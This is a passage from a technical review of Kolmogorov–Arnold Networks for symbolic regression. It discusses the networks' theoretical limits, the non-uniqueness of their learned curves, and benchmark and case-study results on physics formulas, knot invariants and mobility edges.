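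A simulation in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, by Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025; a different Liu from the one who proposed KANs), shows how much KANs benefit when the target function has the structure they assume. They generated data from functions with a known KAN structure and fitted KANs with that same structure. With 20 inputs, ten times as much data reduced the KAN's squared error by a factor of about 12 on the fitted trend, compared with a reduction of about 9% for nearest-neighbour averaging, which doesn't use the structure. They attribute the advantage to the structure of the target function, not to the architecture alone.

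### Why Kolmogorov's theorem does not supply smooth curves

Kolmogorov's theorem gives every continuous function $f$ an exact representation of shape [n, 2n+1, 1], but the classical inner functions are not smooth enough for the approximation theorem. With cubic splines, that theorem requires four continuous derivatives, and these inner functions cannot have even one. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) credits this result to Vitushkin and Gennadi Henkin, who proved it for any set of inner functions that has to work for every $f$. Such functions can at best be Lipschitz continuous, which means that their steepness stays below a fixed limit, although they may have any number of corners. Schmidt-Hieber notes that the outer functions can vary wildly even when $f$ is smooth.

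Smooth curves are possible if, as Kurkova argued, a close approximation is enough. Song, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2-Smoothness*, built a version in which every inner and outer function has two continuous derivatives. It uses $N$ hidden nodes instead of $2n+1$, and its error shrinks as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is 1 for a Lipschitz function and smaller for rougher ones. In the best case, halving the error takes twice as many nodes. The inner curves are smoothed staircases with about $N$ steps. Like Kolmogorov's, they are the same for every $f$, so plotting them reveals nothing about it.

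Adding layers does not remove the difficulty in general either. *Smooth Kolmogorov Arnold networks enabling structural knowledge representation* (2024) explains that Vitushkin's results apply to any finite network of smooth functions. Some smooth functions of several variables cannot be represented exactly by equally smooth functions of fewer variables, however many layers the network has. The case for deep KANs therefore depends on how many of the functions that scientists care about can be represented this way.

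One such function is the four-variable $\exp\big(\tfrac12(\sin\pi u+\sin\pi v)\big)$, with $u$ and $v$ each a sum of two squares, which Liu and colleagues fitted with both two and three layers. On the three-layer shape [4,2,1,1], four squares, two sines and an exponential represent it exactly, and the remaining four of the eleven edges are zero, so the theorem's premise holds. The two-layer network, whose curves oscillated, had four times as many edges, but the theorem guarantees nothing for it unless a smooth representation with nine hidden nodes exists. We cannot tell from the experiment whether no such representation exists or training failed to find one.

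A much wider two-layer network could have used smooth curves. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks* (Ismailov, 2026) shows that straight lines in the first layer and scaled copies of one fixed curve in the second can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, if the hidden layer is wide enough and the fixed curve is not a polynomial. Such a KAN is an MLP with one hidden layer, and its straight lines are no easier to interpret than MLP weights.

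Another of Ismailov's theorems shows that deep KANs can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range even if every edge function must be either a straight line or one fixed continuous curve, as long as that curve is not itself a straight line. A library containing only $x$ and $x^2$ can therefore approximate any such function, given enough nodes and layers. This means that a large network's good fit after symbol fitting is no evidence that the chosen functions have anything to do with the process that produced the data. A good fit is more informative when the network is small, because a few curves can approximate far fewer functions.

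### When a function determines its curves

Statisticians call the parts of a model identifiable if the function that the model computes determines them. Liu, Chatzi and Lai study this question for KANs with one hidden layer:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_d)=\sum_{q=1}^{Q}g_q\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d}\psi_{qj}(x_j)\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $Q$ the number of hidden nodes, $\psi_{qj}$ the inner functions and $g_q$ the outer ones. One obvious freedom is to add a constant to an inner function and subtract it again in the outer function. Centring, which requires every inner and outer function to average zero, removes this freedom, but the paper shows that several others remain.

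**Scale.** Centring does not remove the freedom of scale that makes the pruning threshold arbitrary. Multiplying all the inner functions of a node by the same factor leaves their averages at zero, and the outer function can compensate. The factor can even be −1, which turns the inner curves upside down. More data does not remove this freedom either. Liu, Chatzi and Lai describe a sequence of fits whose predictions approach the true function at the best rate they can prove, while the curves alternate between $\psi$ and $-\psi$ and never converge. This does a reader little harm, because the constants in symbol fitting absorb the change of scale or sign.

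If only one input affects a hidden node, any strictly increasing function can distort the inner curve, and the outer curve can undo the distortion. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $e^{x^2}$ can be computed as $x^2$ followed by $e^u$, $x^4$ followed by $e^{\sqrt u}$, or $x$ itself followed by $e^{u^2}$. This helps explain why *KAN 2.0*, in its kinetic-energy test, fixed the first function of a [1,1,1] network as a square before looking for the second. Without such a choice, the split between the two curves is arbitrary. Pruning can create the same problem inside a larger network by leaving a hidden node with one active input.

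When the outer functions are straight lines, part of an inner function can move from one node to another. For example, a network with two hidden nodes could represent $\sin(\pi x)+y^2$ with $\sin(\pi x)+x^3$ in one node and $y^2-x^3$ in the other, and the cubes would cancel at the output. Reading every curve exactly would still give the right formula. But no ordinary function library contains $\sin(\pi x)+x^3$, and if the software replaced it with the nearest match, the cubes would no longer cancel.

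The paper's positive result is for a single hidden node. The inner functions must be continuous, and at least two must not be constant. The outer function must be continuous and either always rise or always fall. Any two representations of $f$ that meet these conditions have the same inner functions apart from a common scale factor and added constants, and the outer function compensates for the difference. If the inner functions are centred and their overall size is fixed, only their common sign remains free.

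The reason lies in having two inputs. Let $u$ and $v$ be the contributions of two inputs to the hidden sum, with all other inputs held fixed. Suppose a second representation distorts that sum by some function $h$. Because the distorted value must also be a sum of separate contributions,

$$h(u+v)=A(u)+B(v)$$

for some functions $A$ and $B$. Increasing $u$ by $t$ changes the right-hand side by an amount that does not depend on $v$. Increasing $v$ by $t$ changes it by an amount that does not depend on $u$. Both have the same effect on $u+v$, so the two changes are equal and depend only on $t$. Equal steps in therefore give equal steps out, and a continuous function with this property is a straight line. With one input, there is no second contribution to rule out a curved distortion.

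The demonstration function $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ meets every condition. Its outer function, the exponential, always rises, and both inner functions vary. On a [2,1,1] network with a rising or falling outer curve, the only edge functions that can produce it are a sine, a square and an exponential, apart from shifts and scalings, which symbol fitting handles. This helps explain why the demonstration works so well, and why its success is a poor guide to harder cases. The result does not cover an outer sine that rises and falls, a second hidden node or a third layer.

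Liu, Chatzi and Lai leave open the case of several hidden nodes. They say that a proof would have to exclude hidden sums that are scaled and shifted copies of each other. The example of multiplication shows that this exclusion would not be enough.

### Three ways to multiply

*Kolmogorov–Arnold networks in molecular dynamics* (2024) gives another way to build $xy$ from one-variable functions and addition, using logarithms instead of the squares in the two earlier identities.

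| Formula | Shape | Hidden values for $x=3$, $y=2$ | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12[(x+y)^2-(x^2+y^2)]$ | [2,2,1] | 5 and 13 | 12.5 − 6.5 = 6 |
| $\tfrac14[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2]$ | [2,2,1] | 5 and 1 | 6.25 − 0.25 = 6 |
| $\exp(\log x+\log y)$ | [2,1,1] | 1.792 | $e^{1.792}=6$ |

The second formula belongs to an infinite family, because for any number $t$ except zero

$$xy=\frac{1}{4t}\big[(x+ty)^2-(x-ty)^2\big]$$

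Changing $t$ changes the weight of $y$ relative to $x$ inside each node, whereas the harmless scale freedom multiplies all of a node's inputs by the same factor. The curves are not unique even though neither hidden sum is a scaled and shifted copy of the other.

The logarithmic version needs positive inputs, and no continuous [2,1,1] network can multiply exactly if both input ranges include zero. When $x=0$, the output must stay at zero as $y$ varies, so the outer function must be zero over an interval of hidden values. After a small change in $x$, some hidden values still fall inside that interval, so the network outputs zero for some inputs where $xy$ is not zero.

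Training can also produce logarithmic edge functions. When Liu and colleagues trained a [2,5,1] network to divide positive numbers, pruning left a [2,1,1] network that computes $\exp(\log x-\log y)$.

All three forms simplify to $xy$ and count as exact recovery, so the choice among them does not affect whether the extracted formula is correct. Neither do flipped signs, rescaled nodes or terms that cancel. However, none of the three supports a claim about how the underlying process works. If a network learned the area of a rectangle through logarithms, that would not show that area has anything to do with logarithms.

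The choice matters when the constants are slightly wrong. Suppose one constant is off by 2%, and take $x=100$ and $y=1$. If the first formula subtracts 0.49 times the sum of squares instead of 0.5 times, it gives about 200 instead of 100, because the result is a small difference between two large numbers. If the third formula has $1.02\log x$ in place of $\log x$, it gives about 110. Two networks that are equally accurate over the training range can therefore have very different errors outside it, and algebra cannot turn one network's formula into the other's.

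The choice of decomposition also matters when a researcher deletes an edge to see what it does. Deleting the $y^2$ edge from the first formula leaves $xy+\tfrac12y^2$. Deleting the $\log y$ edge from the third leaves $x$. An edge's importance depends on the chosen decomposition and may not correspond to anything in the function itself.

### How far sparsity narrows the choice

The sparsity penalty favours some decompositions over others, but two decompositions can have nearly equal penalties. The two formulas with squares can be compared by hand for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, using the penalty from the standard procedure with weights $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = 1$.

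| | $\tfrac12[(x+y)^2-(x^2+y^2)]$ | $\tfrac14[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2]$ |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer norms | ½, ½, ⅓, ⅓ | ½, ½, ½, ½ |
| Last-layer norms | ⅓, ⅓ | ⅙, ⅙ |
| Total L1 norm | 2.333 | 2.333 |
| Total entropy | 2.059 | 2.079 |
| Penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ | 4.393 | 4.413 |

The two formulas have exactly equal L1 norms, and their total penalties differ by less than half a percent. With $\lambda=0.01$, the difference in the training loss is 0.0002. Which formula has the lower penalty also depends on the arbitrary scale inside the network. If every first-layer curve is halved and the last layer compensates, the outputs stay the same but the penalties become 3.559 and 3.413, so the second formula now has the lower penalty. Experiments are needed to show how often real training runs end at different solutions.

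Sparsity is more decisive when the shapes differ. For positive inputs that share a range, the logarithmic version has two equally active edges in its first layer and one in its last, so its total entropy is only 0.693. It has half as many edges as the other two versions, which makes it the clear choice if the goal is the smallest network. It may not be the most useful description, though, since a scientist would normally just write $xy$.

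In other cases the smaller form is the more revealing one. Liu and colleagues consider Einstein's rule for combining two speeds $u$ and $v$, measured as fractions of the speed of light:

$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv}=\tanh(\operatorname{artanh}u+\operatorname{artanh}v)$$

The relativistic rule for adding speeds can be written in two ways, $\frac{u+v}{1+uv} = \tanh(\operatorname{artanh}u + \operatorname{artanh}v)$, with speeds measured as fractions of the speed of light. Liu and colleagues built the left-hand side by hand from two multiplications, an inversion and two additions, which took a KAN with five layers of edges. The right-hand side needs only two layers, and its inner function $\operatorname{artanh}u$ is what physicists call the rapidity, which adds directly, unlike speed. Liu and colleagues found that pruned networks for physics equations were usually smaller than the ones they designed by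 hand, and they warn that such compression may make a network harder to interpret. Pruning does not always reach the smallest form. For the speed rule, it left a network of shape [2,2,1], which has one more hidden node than the rapidity formula needs.

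## Tests on functions whose formula is known

If researchers know the true formula, they can check whether the extracted formula simplifies to it, regardless of how the network represents the function. Such tests of KANs have mostly used small invented functions and equations from physics textbooks.

### Six small tasks

Liu and colleagues began with six targets simple enough to judge by eye.

| Task | Target | Result |
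|---|---|---|
| Product | $xy$ | [2,2,1], with straight lines and parabolas |
| Quotient of positive numbers | $x/y$ | [2,1,1], with logarithms and an exponential |
| First decimal digit | 0.314 becomes 3 | a spike near each digit's position |
| Bessel function | $\exp(J_0(20x)+y^2)$ | a wavy curve that follows $J_0$ |
| Phase transition | $\tanh(5(x_1^4+x_2^4+x_3^4-1))$ | fourth powers and a tanh |
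| Distance | $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2}$ | [4,2,1,1], the expected layout |

For the distance task, training started from a [4,3,3,1] network with 24 edges, and pruning left 11. In the natural solution, four of the eight first-layer edges are straight lines that form $x_1-x_2$ and $x_3-x_4$, and the other four are zero. For the inputs 5, 2, 6 and 2, the hidden values are 3 and 4. The next two edges square these values, and the last edge takes the square root of their sum, 25.

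The sparsity penalty is also useful for this target. Suppose the hidden nodes held $(3+4)/\sqrt2\approx4.95$ and $(3-4)/\sqrt2\approx-0.71$ instead of 3 and 4. Their squares still add up to 25, so the output is the same, but every input has a sloping line to both nodes and the two differences can no longer be read from the network. If all inputs have the same range, centred on zero, this version has a first-layer L1 norm about 41% higher and an entropy of 2.08 instead of 1.39. The penalty therefore clearly favours the readable version, unlike in the case of the two ways to multiply with squares.

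The digit and Bessel tasks show that the curves are visible, but they don't test whether the procedure can extract a formula. The operator library has no natural entry for a step from one digit to the next, and it lacks $J_0$ unless the user adds it. Liu and colleagues show one finished network for each of the six tasks and give no success rate, so the examples establish that the procedure can work but not how often it does.

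Liu and colleagues also tried a harder kind of problem, in which no variable is labelled as the output. The data had six variables, with $x_3=\exp(\sin x_1+x_2^2)$, $x_5=x_4^3$ and $x_6$ unrelated to the rest. They made fake rows by shuffling each column separately, which broke these relations, and trained the KAN to distinguish real rows from fake ones. They fixed its last edge as a narrow bell curve, which is close to 1 only when its input is close to zero. The rest of the network therefore had to learn a quantity that is near zero for real rows, such as $\sin x_1+x_2^2-\log x_3$. One random seed led to the relation among the first three variables and another to the relation between $x_4$ and $x_5$, so a single training run would have found only one of them.

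### Equations from Feynman's lectures

The Feynman dataset, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark compiled, contains equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks. Liu and colleagues used 27 that have at least two variables, after removing the physical units. Newton's law of gravity, for example, has nine symbols in its original form and becomes a function of six variables:

$$\frac{a}{(b-1)^2+(c-d)^2+(e-f)^2}$$

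For each equation, they compared a KAN whose shape they had worked out by hand, unpruned KANs with two to six layers of edges, pruned KANs, and MLPs. They refined the KAN grids from 3 intervals to 200, tried three random seeds for each setting, and kept the best result.

The pruned networks were smaller than the hand-built ones mainly in their number of layers. The smallest pruned KAN with a test error below 0.01 had fewer layers than the hand-built one for 18 of the 27 equations, and the same shape for seven. Three of those 18 networks had more edges than the hand-built version.

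Liu and colleagues call KANs and MLPs comparable in accuracy on average. Of the 27 equations, the best pruned KAN had a lower error than the best MLP on 15 and a higher one on 12. Pruning did little harm to accuracy, since the best pruned KAN was more accurate than the best unpruned one on 14 equations. The researchers suspect that these equations are too smooth and simple for KANs to gain an advantage. The comparison is rough, because they chose the best networks by test error, and because one version of the paper gives the MLPs' width as 5 and the other as 20, with the same error figures.

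Liu and colleagues report the networks' shapes and prediction errors, but not how many of the 27 formulas they could extract exactly. Most of the pruned networks had errors between 0.00001 and 0.01. Errors of this size are normal for a spline fit but far above machine precision, which Liu and colleagues treat as the sign of a correct formula.

### Adding speeds near the speed of light

The two-layer form of the relativistic rule for adding speeds follows from the addition rule for the hyperbolic tangent:

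$$\tanh(a+b)=\frac{\tanh a+\tanh b}{1+\tanh a\,\tanh b}$$

Setting $a=\operatorname{artanh}u$ and $b=\operatorname{artanh}v$ in the identity $\tanh(a+b)=(\tanh a+\tanh b)/(1+\tanh a\tanh b)$ turns the right-hand side into $(u+v)/(1+uv)$, the relativistic formula for adding velocities as fractions of the speed of light. If a spaceship moves at half the speed of light and fires a probe forward at half the speed of light relative to itself, the formula gives the probe a speed of $1/1.25=0.8$. Adding rapidities gives the same result, since each speed has a rapidity of $\operatorname{artanh}0.5\approx0.549$, the two add up to about 1.099, and the tanh of that is 0.8. A [2,1,1] network can therefore compute the formula with two artanh curves and one tanh.

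Liu and colleagues suggest that someone who had never heard of rapidity could discover it by looking at such a network. That is plausible, but their result does not show it. The pruned network, with its extra hidden node, had an error of 0.0012, about the same as the hand-built KAN's and roughly twice the MLP's. They do not give an extracted formula. One possible reason for the extra node is that artanh grows without limit as a speed approaches that of light. It is 2.65 at 0.99 of light speed and 3.80 at 0.999, so no spline on a bounded grid can fit it over the whole range. Symbol fitting would also have needed help, since the ten-function library in *Hello, KAN!* includes tanh but not artanh.

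A simpler equation in the same set, $1/(1+ab)$, shows why Liu and colleagues warn that compact networks can be harder to read. It comes from the formula for the focal length of a lens. The hand-built shape, [2,2,1,1], multiplies $a$ by $b$ and then takes a reciprocal, as a person would. Pruning found a [2,1,1] network. For positive inputs, that shape can compute the function exactly as

$$\tfrac12-\tfrac12\tanh\left(\tfrac12\log a+\tfrac12\log b\right)$$

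Every function in the formula is in the tutorial's library, and the formula is correct; for example, it gives 1/7 when $a=2$ and $b=3$. But few people would connect two logarithms and an S-shaped curve with a reciprocal or a lens. Computer algebra can recover the simple form only if the fitted constants are close enough to ½ for someone to round them. A scientist might well do better to keep the slightly larger network.

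### Functions with no symbol in the library

Many special functions, such as Bessel functions and elliptic integrals, cannot be written with ordinary operations. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on each of 15 special functions of two variables. They did not know beforehand whether these could be built from functions of one variable, and they say an exact construction would be mathematically surprising.

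Small KANs approximated the functions closely. A [2,2,1] network was enough to reach an error of 0.005 on the Bessel function of the first kind, with both its order and its argument as inputs. The hardest case, a modified Bessel function, needed a [2,4,3,2,1,1] network, with 29 edges, to get the error just below 0.01. On all 15 functions, the best KAN had a lower error than the best MLP, by margins from 13% to a factor of more than 300.

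Five of the 15 functions are spherical harmonics, which describe patterns on a sphere and do have short formulas in sines and cosines. Two of these five vary only with latitude, so a single curve is enough to represent each, and the KAN errors of about 0.0000002 are unsurprising. The other ten functions are more interesting evidence.

For those ten, a user gets a set of unnamed curves. Liu and colleagues point out that this could still save memory, because a few one-variable tables can replace a large two-variable table. A [2,2,1] network with 200 intervals per curve stores about 1,200 spline coefficients, while a 200-by-200 table has 40,000 entries. The curves are less useful as an explanation. If six smooth curves approximate a Bessel function but match nothing in the library, a reader can see them all and still not know what they mean.

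An unfamiliar function is easier to identify when it depends on one variable and sits on its own edge, as $J_0(20x)$ can in $\exp(J_0(20x)+y^2)$. A physicist might recognise the shrinking waves in the edge's plot and add $J_0$ to the library. A conventional symbolic-regression program could also use $J_0$ if the user added it to the program's list of functions, but the KAN's plot can suggest what to add.

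### A replication of the product task

Kucherenko and Shah (2026, *Geometry-Aware R-Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*) wrote their own KAN software in MATLAB and successfully repeated two of the original demonstrations before testing a new design. One of the two used the common test function $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$. Their results for $xy$, from 1,000 training points, show what each stage contributes.

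| Stage | Parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full [2,5,1] network | 255 | 0.0072 |
| Pruned and retrained [2,2,1] network | 102 | 0.00052 |
| After symbol fitting | 9 | $2.6\times10^{-17}$ |

Pruning and retraining cut the error by a factor of 14, and symbol fitting then reduced it to the computer's rounding error. Each spline edge has 17 parameters, so pruning from 15 edges to six lowered the parameter count from 255 to 102. The symbolic formula has nine constants. Six are the weights and offsets in two weighted sums of $x$ and $y$, two are the coefficients that multiply the squares of those sums, and the last is added at the end.

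Liu and colleagues found that their network computed the product $xy$ from $(x+y)^2-(x^2+y^2)$. Kucherenko and Shah describe their network as consistent with using $(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2$. If their description is right, the two teams extracted the same correct formula from networks that computed it differently.

An independent implementation makes it less likely that the original results depended on a quirk of pykan. But Kucherenko and Shah knew the formula and started from the same network shape as Liu and colleagues, so they did not test whether a user without that knowledge would succeed.

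An ordinary KAN did badly on one target in the same paper, $\sin(\pi x)+y^2$ with 2 added inside a rectangle, so that the surface jumps at the rectangle's edges. The KAN had a test error of 0.277, compared with 0.114 for an MLP with about twice as many parameters. The comparison somewhat favours the MLP, because Kucherenko and Shah chose the MLP from ten configurations but report only one ordinary KAN. Most of the KAN's error was close to the jump.

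A [2,2,1] network could represent the target exactly if two of its first-layer curves could jump, but splines cannot. To see why this layout is sufficient, let $s$ be how many of the conditions $|x|<0.5$ and $|y|<0.4$ a point meets. Then $s^2-s$ is 2 inside the rectangle and 0 elsewhere. When Kucherenko and Shah supplied the rectangle's boundary as a formula and left the KAN to learn only the smooth part, the error fell to 0.092.

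### KANs among symbolic-regression programs

Liu and colleagues concede that KANs ranked second to last on GEOBENCH, a benchmark of geometric formulas that was under anonymous review for ICLR in 2024. Only EQL, another method based on a neural network, ranked lower. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to KANs' ability to fit functions with no symbolic form, which means KANs are not limited to short expressions. They would like to restrict KANs in future to improve their performance on such benchmarks.

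Liu and colleagues reply that rankings leave out the chance to inspect and correct a KAN, and its ability to fit functions outside a preset list. Both points are reasonable, but there is little evidence for them. Liu and colleagues built the Bessel example themselves, and they did not compare how quickly or how often people reach the right formula with a KAN and with other software. A patient expert may still get good results from a method that ranks low for automatic use. The ranking matters more for someone who wants a formula without manual work.

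More elaborate methods that use KANs have done much better. In *KAN-SR*, Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025) tested their method on SRSD, a version of the Feynman dataset whose input ranges resemble real measurements, and compared its rates of exact recovery with those of PySR, a genetic-algorithm program.

| SRSD equations | KAN-SR | PySR |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93.3% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 30% |
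| Hard | 12% | 4% |

KAN-SR recovered more equations at every level, but its method differs greatly from training a KAN, pruning it and naming the curves. It can begin with a brute-force search over simple products and quotients, such as $\theta_1x_0x_1+\theta_2$, where the $\theta$ values are constants to fit. If one of these fits well enough, the program stops without training a KAN. It also borrows tests from AI Feynman, an earlier program by Udrescu and colleagues. For example, if adding the same amount to two inputs leaves the output unchanged, the program replaces both with their difference. In the law of gravity, this would turn six coordinates into three differences. The program then tries single-layer KANs, whose units can add or multiply, and moves to deeper KANs only if everything else has failed.

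Many physics equations are simple products and quotients, so the brute-force step alone could solve much of the easy set. The recovery rates do not separate its contribution from that of the KANs. The PySR figures come from an earlier paper by Matsubara and colleagues, and Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez did not rerun PySR under their own conditions. The results are good evidence for the combined system, but they give little indication of how a plain pruned KAN would rank.

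KAN-SR also has a way to avoid choosing a hyperbolic cosine over a square for a slightly smaller error. When fitting symbols, it can multiply each candidate function's squared error by $5^\Theta$, where $\Theta$ is the function's complexity rating. A function rated one step more complex is then chosen over a simpler one only if its squared error is less than a fifth as large. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez describe the ratings as arbitrary and say they tuned them during their experiments, so this is another setting that a user with an unfamiliar problem would have to guess.

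In one small comparison, a KAN found the expected formula and PySR did not. *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) tested both methods on the masses of a family of particles that includes the proton and the neutron. Physicists have long had a formula for these masses in terms of two quantum numbers, isospin and hypercharge. The KAN's formula had the expected form and typically missed the masses by 1.10 MeV. PySR, given only the two quantum numbers, produced a different formula with an error of 3.18 MeV. Adding squares and other useful combinations of these numbers as inputs reduced PySR's error to 0.75 MeV, lower than the KAN's, but its formula still had the wrong form.

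PySR had the lowest error here, but the KAN did best at recovering the formula. This family has only four different combinations of isospin and hypercharge values, so many short formulas with three or four constants will fit the masses closely, and only prior knowledge of the physics could show which one was right.

How well PySR does depends heavily on the equation. *DeepPySR* (2026), which presents an extension of PySR, reports that PySR exactly recovered a bell curve of one variable from 1,000 noise-free samples, but stalled at a mean squared error of about 0.013 on the law of gravity with seven variables. Gravity was also the hardest of the 27 Feynman equations for the pruned KANs of Liu and colleagues, but the errors in the two studies are not comparable because the variables were scaled differently.

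Every method has more room to improve on harder benchmarks. *SURFACEBENCH* (Kabra, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether programs could find equations for curved surfaces. In the first version of the paper, conventional symbolic regression recovered 6% of the equations, and methods based on large language models recovered 4%.

Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare. *Call for Action* (2025), an update to the widely used SRBench benchmark, attributes this difficulty to the variety of algorithms, datasets and evaluation criteria. The meaning of "exact recovery" can vary even within one paper. *DeepPySR* defines it as an $R^2$ of at least $1-10^{-8}$, but also applies the term to a fit of the gravity equation with an $R^2$ of 0.998. Neither value establishes that the recovered formula is algebraically equivalent to the original.

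### Clean data, few variables and the right symbols

Most of these tests are easier than real problems, mainly because their data contain no noise. With random measurement errors of 0.001, the drop in error that marked success in the replication of $xy$ would have disappeared. A researcher could still prefer the nine-parameter formula because it is simpler, but the data would be less clear evidence for it.

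Functions of few variables need fewer edges, which makes them easier for edge-by-edge fitting because it has to get every edge right. If it picked the correct function 95% of the time, independently for each edge, it would get all three edges of a [2,1,1] network right 86% of the time, all 11 edges of the distance network 57% of the time, and all edges of a 24-edge network 29% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, but a high success rate on two-variable functions still may not carry over to functions of ten variables. Even on the Feynman equations, the outcome may depend on routine choices, so *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) uses ten of these equations to study how sensitive the extracted formulas are to such choices.

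A researcher who knows that the target formula contains a sine will make sure the library of candidate functions includes sine, and may leave out functions that could be mistaken for it. When the formula is unknown, nobody can be sure that the library contains the right functions, and enlarging it adds more functions that closely resemble the right ones. A test would be more realistic if the library were chosen by someone who had not seen the formula.

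The range of the data can also determine whether the formula can be recovered. Liu and colleagues drew speeds from the whole range from −1 to 1, where the factor $1+uv$ often differs substantially from 1. If both speeds are about 0.0001 of the speed of light, the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the relativistic formula differs from plain addition by one part in 100 million. No method could recover the relativistic formula from ordinary measurements at such speeds, and $u+v$ would be the sensible answer.

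Failures on known formulas are more informative than successes. If a method cannot recover a short equation from perfect data, even with the right functions on its list of candidates, there is little reason to trust it with noisy measurements of an unknown law. Success shows that training, pruning and symbol fitting can work together under favourable conditions, but the method must still be tested on data that were not generated from a known formula.

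## Formulas extracted in mathematics, physics and finance

Researchers have tried the procedure on problems from several fields, but in most cases they already knew the answer or its general form. A case study can rediscover a known result, refine a known rule or find something new. The difference matters because researchers make choices at every step, and they can steer a network towards a formula much more easily if they have already seen it.

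### The signature of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same when someone bends or stretches the loop without cutting it. One invariant, the signature, is an even whole number that comes from algebra, while others describe the geometry of the space around the knot. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained an MLP to predict the signature from other invariants and measured which inputs most influenced its predictions. These were the longitudinal translation, written $L$, and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$. Working with mathematicians, the team arrived at a new theorem that connects the algebra to the geometry.

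Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to predict a knot's signature from 17 other invariants, treating the signature as one of 14 classes. A [17,1,14] network with about 200 parameters classified 81.6% of the test knots correctly. DeepMind's MLP reached 78% with about 300,000 parameters, though this comparison doesn't show how small an MLP could be and still perform as well. In the plot of the KAN, the edge from $\mu_r$ stood out most, followed by those from $\mu_i$ and $L$. A KAN trained on only these three inputs reached 78.2%.

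The two teams agreed on the three inputs but ranked their importance differently. Davies and colleagues had found that the signature depends mostly on $\mu_i$, but in the KAN experiments $\mu_r$ alone gave 65.0% accuracy and $\mu_i$ alone gave 43.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that small differences in method may explain the disagreement.

To get a formula, they treated the signature as an ordinary number and trained new KANs on the three inputs. The human formula they hoped to match is

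$$\frac{L\mu_r}{\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2}$$

which is the real part of $L/\mu$, where $\mu=\mu_r+i\mu_i$.

| Formula | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human formula | 83.1% |
| Automatic, from a [3,1] network | 62.6% |
| Automatic, from a [3,1,1] network | 71.9% |
| Automatic, from a [3,2,1] network | 84.0% |
| One [3,1] network divided by another | 77.8% |
| [3,2,1] network refitted as a fraction | 82.8% |

The most accurate formula beats the human one by 0.9 percentage points, but it has more than 20 fitted constants and combines a sine, a tangent, an arctangent, a cube and several bell curves. Although the two formulas' outputs are almost the same ($r^2 = 0.997$), nobody would guess the human formula from reading the more accurate one.

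The formula that does look familiar is the refitted fraction. Dividing its top and bottom by 4.76, to make it easier to compare with the human formula, gives approximately

$$\frac{L\mu_r}{1.27\,\mu_r^2+0.74\,\mu_i^2+0.65\,\mu_i}$$

The formula has the right numerator, but its denominator has an extra term and gives the two squares unequal weights. Liu and colleagues obtained it by assuming that the answer was one polynomial divided by another and fitting the trained network to that form. This assumption supplies much of the human formula's structure. They also assumed a division when they trained one KAN for the numerator and another for the denominator. The resulting formula ignored $\mu_i$ and still reached 77.8%.

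The 81.6% network classified well but could not represent the human formula. Because it has one hidden node, its prediction depends only on a sum of separate contributions from each input, and the human formula is not a function of any such sum.

Liu and colleagues also applied their shuffled-rows method, which doesn't require choosing an output variable, to the knots. They trained 200 networks on 18 variables and found three groups of related variables. These corresponded to the signature relation again, the definition of the cusp volume as a product of two translations, and a known inequality between the length of a short closed path and the injectivity radius, another geometric invariant. Liu and colleagues write that they "have not discovered anything new yet", but the study shows that a small KAN can pick out the relevant variables, which is useful even without a formula.

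### The boundary between conducting and trapped electrons

In a perfect crystal, an electron's wave spreads through the whole material. Disorder can trap the wave in one place, an effect called Anderson localization. The mobility edge is the boundary between conditions where waves spread and conditions where they stay trapped. Liu and colleagues simulated three one-dimensional models whose mobility edges theorists had already derived exactly.

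The KAN classified each simulated state as spread out or trapped. Its last edge function was fixed as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns a number into a probability. The sigmoid's input is zero at the boundary between the two classes, so setting the formula for that input to zero gives the boundary, called the mobility edge. For the first model, Liu and colleagues' hypothetical user Alice, here a physics student, assumes that the strength of the potential at the mobility edge is a function of energy, so the KAN has only one curve to learn.

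The exact boundary of the second model is $\alpha E+2V-2=0$, where $E$ is the energy, $V$ the strength of the potential and $\alpha$ a number that sets its shape. Alice trains a [4,2,1,1] network, notices that nearly all its curves are lines or parabolas, and restricts the operator library to those two. The software then gives a formula with seven terms. Dividing it by 21.06, its coefficient of $\alpha E$, gives approximately

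$$\alpha E+2.14V-2.59+0.17\alpha^2+0.07E^2+0.04\alpha+0.03E=0$$

This formula classifies 99.0% of the states correctly, compared with 99.2% for the exact law. The $E^2$ and $\alpha^2$ terms are probably left over from building the product $\alpha E$ out of squares.

Liu and colleagues suggest deleting the small terms and rounding the coefficients to small integers, which they say brings Alice close to the true answer. Deleting the last four terms leaves $\alpha E+2.14V-2.59=0$. The 2.14 rounds correctly to 2, but the 2.59 rounds to 3 instead of 2. When $\alpha=0$, the true boundary is at $V=1$, while the trimmed formula's boundary is at $V=1.21$. The deleted terms were small but not negligible, because $E^2$ and $\alpha^2$ are never negative and removing them shifts the boundary in one direction. Someone who did not know the answer would have to refit the constants after deleting the terms,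 and would still need a reason to prefer whole numbers.

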